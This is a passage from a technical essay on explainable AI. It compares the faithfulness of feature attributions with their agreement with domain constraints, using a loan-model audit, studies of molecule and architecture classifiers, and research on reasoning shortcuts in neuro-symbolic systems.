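The error in the explanation about credit enquiries is the easiest to miss, because the explanation breaks no rule and names something that lenders often consider. Only testing it on the network would give anyone a reason to question it. The explanation about marriage at least attracts attention, but it would lead the lender to look for discrimination that isn't present in this network.

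Passing both tests doesn't show that the network's reasoning is acceptable either. The rules might fail to forbid a factor that they should, such as the applicant's postcode. A faithful explanation that cited the postcode would then pass.

### When the network breaks the rule

For this applicant, the attribution (0.5, 0.2) is exactly right. Its infidelity is 0 when the tester removes one feature at a time, but it breaks the rule about income. A program could remove the violation by changing the 0.2 to 0. This would raise the infidelity to (0² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.02, and the network would still count a high income against applicants.

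Shanklin and colleagues point out that developers use explanations of wrong predictions to find the feature responsible, and that an unfaithful explanation can hide the source of the error and lead developers to fix the wrong thing. A developer who saw only the repaired attribution would have no reason to look at income. The network needs repairing, and the developer can then compute a new explanation.

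Asael and colleagues' repairs to counterfactuals don't have this problem. Their rules describe which people or homes can exist, and their program reruns the network on each repaired record, so the result is still a true statement about the network. The income rule describes how the network *should* behave, so changing the attribution to fit it makes the attribution false.

Some faithful explanations will look absurd. Morris and Horrocks proved that some of their networks label everything as a publication. A complete account of those networks must include that rule, even if it contradicts an ontology of universities.

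One reply is that the rule itself may be wrong or incomplete. If the loan belongs to a scheme for people on low incomes, a high income is a good reason to refuse it, and the lender should correct the rule instead of the network. When a faithful explanation violates a rule, the network and the rule disagree, and someone who knows the subject has to decide which is wrong. The possibility of a bad rule doesn't support repairing the explanation, because the repair would replace a true description of the network with a false one.

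### Why the joint count matters

Suppose a lender audits 200 explanations, with a fixed pass mark for faithfulness:

| | Satisfies the constraints | Breaks a constraint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| Unfaithful | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The lender could report that 70% of the explanations are faithful and 80% satisfy the constraints, but readers couldn't work out from these rates that 55% pass both tests. The joint rate could be anywhere from 50%, if the 60 unfaithful explanations and the 40 that break a constraint didn't overlap, to 70%, if every faithful explanation also satisfied the constraints. Multiplying the rates gives 56%, which happens to be close here, but this calculation is only valid if the two results are unrelated.

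If the lender used the constraint check as a filter, it would keep 160 of the 200 explanations, of which 110, or about 69%, are faithful. Among all 200, 70% are faithful, so in this audit the filter does not help select faithful explanations.

Repairing explanations can make the figures even more misleading. Suppose the lender edits all 40 explanations that break a constraint, and none of the edited versions is faithful. The share that satisfies the constraints rises from 80% to 100%, the share that is faithful falls from 70% to 55%, and the joint rate stays at 55%. If the lender published only the constraint result, it would appear to have solved the problem, even though 30 applicants who would have received faithful explanations now receive unfaithful ones.

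An average of the two rates, which is 75% before the repairs and 77.5% after them, would hide this too. Stan and colleagues observe that successful systems typically treat mismatches between the knowledge and the network as signals to act on, and don't hide them in a single aggregate score.

### Using constraints to choose the test inputs

Constraints can also resolve some disagreements between faithfulness metrics by ruling out test inputs that could never occur. In the three-feature loan network from earlier, the Shapley attribution (0.4, 0.4, 0.1) and the occlusion attribution (0, 0, 0.1) swapped faithfulness rankings depending on whether the tester removed one feature or two.

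Suppose that large debts and short work histories always occur together, so x1 = x2. This is an artificial rule, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. For the applicant with all three features, only three of the seven possible removals leave an applicant who could exist:

| Features removed | Actual drop | Drop predicted by Shapley | Drop predicted by occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
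| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The infidelity is 0 for Shapley and (0 + 0.64 + 0.64) / 3, or about 0.427, for occlusion. Shapley has no error on any feasible removal, so occlusion can't score better however the tester weights the three removals.

This use of constraints fits the scheme of Shanklin and colleagues, which lets the comparisons depend on reference information, provided the tester declares it independently of the explanation. A tester who picked the rules after seeing which attribution scored better under them would not meet that condition.

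The restricted test can't determine how to divide the 0.8 between debt and work history. The attributions (0.8, 0, 0.1), (0, 0.8, 0.1) and even (5, −4.2, 0.1) also have an infidelity of 0. The test can't identify which features the network uses, either. A network that computes 0.1 + 0.8·x1 + 0.1·x3 ignores work history but gives every feasible applicant the same score as ours.

The difference matters when an input is infeasible. If a clerk forgets to enter the applicant's debt, the record becomes (0, 1, 1). Our network still gives a score of 1.0, while the other network's score falls to 0.2. Developers who need to know how a network handles faulty records or manipulated applications have to test infeasible inputs as well. The same applies if the rule might stop being true, for example when the lender moves into a new market. The tester should then report the feasible and unrestricted results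 separately, because combining them would revive the dispute that the constraint had settled.

### Explaining molecules with an ontology

A few studies combine machine-readable knowledge with some measure of how well the explanation matches the network. Himmelhuber, Grimm and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability*, explained a graph network that classifies molecules as mutagenic (able to cause genetic mutations) or not. Their method has four steps:

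1. GNNExplainer, a standard method for graph networks, selects the part of each molecule that seems to matter most to the prediction.
2. A rule learner looks for descriptions in the ontology's vocabulary, such as "contains nitrogen dioxide", that separate the molecules the network calls mutagenic from the rest.
3. For a new molecule, a reasoner checks which descriptions apply and finds a smallest set of statements from which each one follows. For example, a molecule contains a ring of size 5 because it contains a hetero-aromatic ring of size 5, and every such ring is a ring of size 5.
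4. The program calculates how many of the atoms or bonds behind the description also appear in GNNExplainer's selection.

Himmelhuber and colleagues call the result of the last step fidelity, although it measures overlap with another explanation rather than agreement with the network's outputs. A methyl group has three carbon-hydrogen bonds, so if GNNExplainer selected two of them, the fidelity of "contains a methyl group" would be 0.67.

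The reasoner accepts a description only if it follows from the ontology and the facts about the molecule, so every explanation agrees with the knowledge base by construction. Fidelity still varied a great deal. The average for individual descriptions ranged from 64% to 100%, and it was lower when the network's prediction was wrong:

| Network's answer | Fidelity when correct | Fidelity when wrong |
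|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | 0.96 (371 molecules) | 0.66 (29 molecules) |
| Not mutagenic | 0.82 (374 molecules) | 0.44 (26 molecules) |

Himmelhuber and colleagues regard the lower values for wrong predictions as a sign that the metric is valid, because a good method shouldn't produce convincing explanations for wrong predictions. But a wrong prediction also has a faithful explanation, so the lower values may only mean that the method explains wrong predictions badly.

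Their measure also assumes that GNNExplainer is faithful. The rule learner found the description "contains phenanthrene", a structure that chemists consider a strong sign of mutagenicity but that nobody could identify in GNNExplainer's output. Himmelhuber and colleagues say their method uncovered a part of the network's decision-making. The description could equally be a fact about mutagenic molecules that the network doesn't use. Removing the structure and running the network again would test this more directly.

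### Comparing attributions with an expert graph

*EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues, 2021) measures how far attributions agree with experts. Its network identifies a building's architectural style from a photograph of the facade. One part detects 14 kinds of element, such as pointed arches and portholes, and another uses these to choose among four styles. A knowledge graph based on the work of art historians links each element to the styles it is typical of.

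For each photograph, a program uses SHAP to find how each element contributed to each style. It then builds a second graph, with a link when a detected element counts towards a style or when the absence of an element counts against one. The metric, SHAP GED (graph edit distance), is essentially the number of links that conflict with the experts' graph, so lower is better. In one example, the network detected a trefoil arch, which the experts consider typical of Gothic buildings, but SHAP showed it contributing to "Renaissance", so that link is a conflict.

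Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also tried to reduce the conflicts by training the network differently. When an attribution conflicted with the graph, they increased the penalty on the detector. They tried four versions of this:

| Training | Accuracy | SHAP GED |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.8% | 0.93 |
| Linear penalty for each detected element | 86.3% | 0.69 |
| Exponential penalty for each detected element | 88.6% | 1.16 |
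| Linear penalty for the whole image | 87.2% | 0.55 |
| Exponential penalty for the whole image | 88.6% | 1.09 |

This approach changes the network instead of editing its explanations, so it avoids the problem with repairs. Both linear versions reduced the conflicts, but both exponential versions increased them, even though all four were supposed to penalise the same thing. The versions with the most conflicts were also the most accurate. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues note that training and the SHAP calculation both involve randomness, so small differences may not mean much.

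The experts' graph may also leave out useful evidence. When the researchers classified buildings with the graph alone, by adding up the detected elements typical of each style, they got only 54.79% right. The graph lists five elements for Baroque, and three of them (rounded arches, lintelled doorways and portholes) are also typical of Renaissance buildings. A facade with only those three would get the same total for both styles.

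The comparison also treats any element the experts didn't list for a style as untypical of it, which is a closed-world assumption. SHAP showed flat arches contributing to "Renaissance", but the graph links them only to the Hispanic-Muslim style. The metric counts this as a conflict whether the network made a mistake or the list has a gap.

SHAP GED, which Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues describe as a measure of interpretability, is closer to a measure of constraint satisfaction. It compares the attributions with expert knowledge and doesn't test whether SHAP describes the network accurately. A low score could mean that the network uses the same evidence as the experts, or that SHAP misdescribes the network. Neither this study nor that of Himmelhuber and colleagues reports the joint count from the audit, which is how many explanations pass separate tests of faithfulness and constraint satisfaction.

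### Reasoning shortcuts

The architectural network learnt its elements from photographs in which people had labelled them. Many systems that combine a network with logical rules have no such labels. The network turns an image into concepts, fixed rules turn the concepts into an answer, and training corrects only the answer. The network can then learn the wrong meanings for the concepts and still get every answer right, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

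Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, give a simple example. A network sees two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the rule returns their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network that mistakes every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 still gets every answer right:

| Digits in the image | Concepts in the network | Exclusive-or of the digits | Exclusive-or of the concepts |
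|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the image "0, 1", the system's explanation would be that the first digit is 1 and the second is 0. This satisfies the rule, and it would probably also pass a faithfulness test on the concepts. If the tester changes the network's first concept from 1 to 0, the answer changes as the explanation implies. The explanation is right about the values inside the network but wrong about what they represent. An explanation that relies on a reasoning shortcut can therefore pass both tests.

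Bortolotti and colleagues also describe a driving system with the rule that the vehicle must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the vehicle still stops every time. But if somebody reuses the network in an emergency vehicle that is allowed to cross red lights, the same mistake could make the vehicle drive at a pedestrian.

They trace shortcuts to the structure of the rules, the training examples, the training objective and the network's design. Researchers have tried several remedies, such as training on more than one task so that confused concepts are more likely to cause errors. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, the only general and certain remedy is to train with labelled concepts, which datasets rarely provide. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) reports that shortcuts appeared naturally in artificial and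 real tasks, and that how well each remedy worked depended on the model and the task.

### When constraints fix the meaning of concepts

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino examine when the constraints allow only one meaning for each concept. They treat the meanings as a mapping from the network's outputs to labels, and define a shortcut as any mapping that satisfies the constraints but isn't the intended one.

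Suppose four outputs should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the constraints require only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two add up to 3. If each label belongs to exactly one output, eight mappings satisfy the constraints, and seven of them are shortcuts. Specifying that the first output means 0 leaves two mappings, and also specifying that the second means 1 leaves only the intended one.

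We can test for a shortcut by swapping two labels. If the constraints still hold, there is one. Takemura and colleagues show that a shortcut can exist even when every swap breaks the constraints. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the constraint is that each is one more than the output before it, counting 0 as the number after 2. Every swap breaks this constraint, but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) both satisfy it.

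They then counted the shortcuts in eight tasks from the benchmark by Bortolotti and colleagues, stopping at 10,000:

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts if outputs may share a label | Shortcuts if each label has one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of digits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of digits from 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of even or odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Equations with digits | 4 | 4 | 0 |
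| Driving, real images (BDD-OIA) | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 |
| Driving, artificial images (SDD-OIA) | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 |
| 3D objects (CLE4EVR) | 8 | At least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Geometric patterns (Kandinsky) | 8 | At least 10,000 | 3,455 |

A rule that each label must have one output eliminated every shortcut in only two of the eight tasks. The counts for the last four tasks probably overstate the problem, because Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight artificial examples for each, and a full training set would rule out more mappings. Counting the shortcuts that the constraints allow also doesn't show how often a trained network would learn one.

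A repair program that fixes the meaning of one output at a time removed all the shortcuts in six tasks. On the real driving images it had to fix all 21 outputs, which amounts to labelling every concept. On the artificial driving images and the 3D objects, it failed to remove all the shortcuts within 100 steps. These failures may come from the software rather than the constraints, because each step fixes a new output, and fixing every output leaves only one mapping by definition.

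Confirming that no shortcut exists is coNP-complete, as is checking that a set of features guarantees a prediction, so large sets of constraints can be hard to verify. Even a successful check covers only systems whose rules someone has written down. Ordinary networks can have similar faults. Bortolotti and colleagues give the example of a filter that responds to both red lights and pedestrians.

### What a joint report should record

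Stan and colleagues recommend reporting faithfulness and constraint satisfaction alongside accuracy, but two extra percentages wouldn't have revealed most of the problems above. A useful report would record:

- The faithfulness specification, the baseline and the pass mark, and whether the test allowed infeasible inputs.
- What the constraints applied to (outputs, explanations or test inputs), and whether claims had to follow from the knowledge base or merely not contradict it.
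- The version of the knowledge base and, as Stan and colleagues advise, any exceptions in force.
- The four joint counts, for all the explanations and for those that could have broken a constraint.
- Every repair, with the original explanation and the faithfulness of both versions.
- For each faithful explanation that breaks a constraint, whether an expert blamed the network, the rule or the translation.
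- For explanations that name internal concepts, how often those concepts match labels that people gave to the same inputs.

Stan and colleagues would add whether the explanation covers one decision or the whole network, and whether it only approximates the network's behaviour or is guaranteed to match it. They also recommend tracking how explanations change after each model update, since an audit of the old network gives little information about the new one.

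The violation rate and the joint rate can change considerably when we count only explanations to which a constraint could apply. Suppose the constraints could have applied to only 80 of the 200 explanations in the audit. These 80 must include all 40 violations, so their violation rate is 50%, compared with 20% for the whole audit. If 25 of the 80 passed both tests, their joint rate is about 31%, compared with 55% for the whole audit. Most of the explanations that passed both tests would then have satisfied the constraints only because none applied to them.
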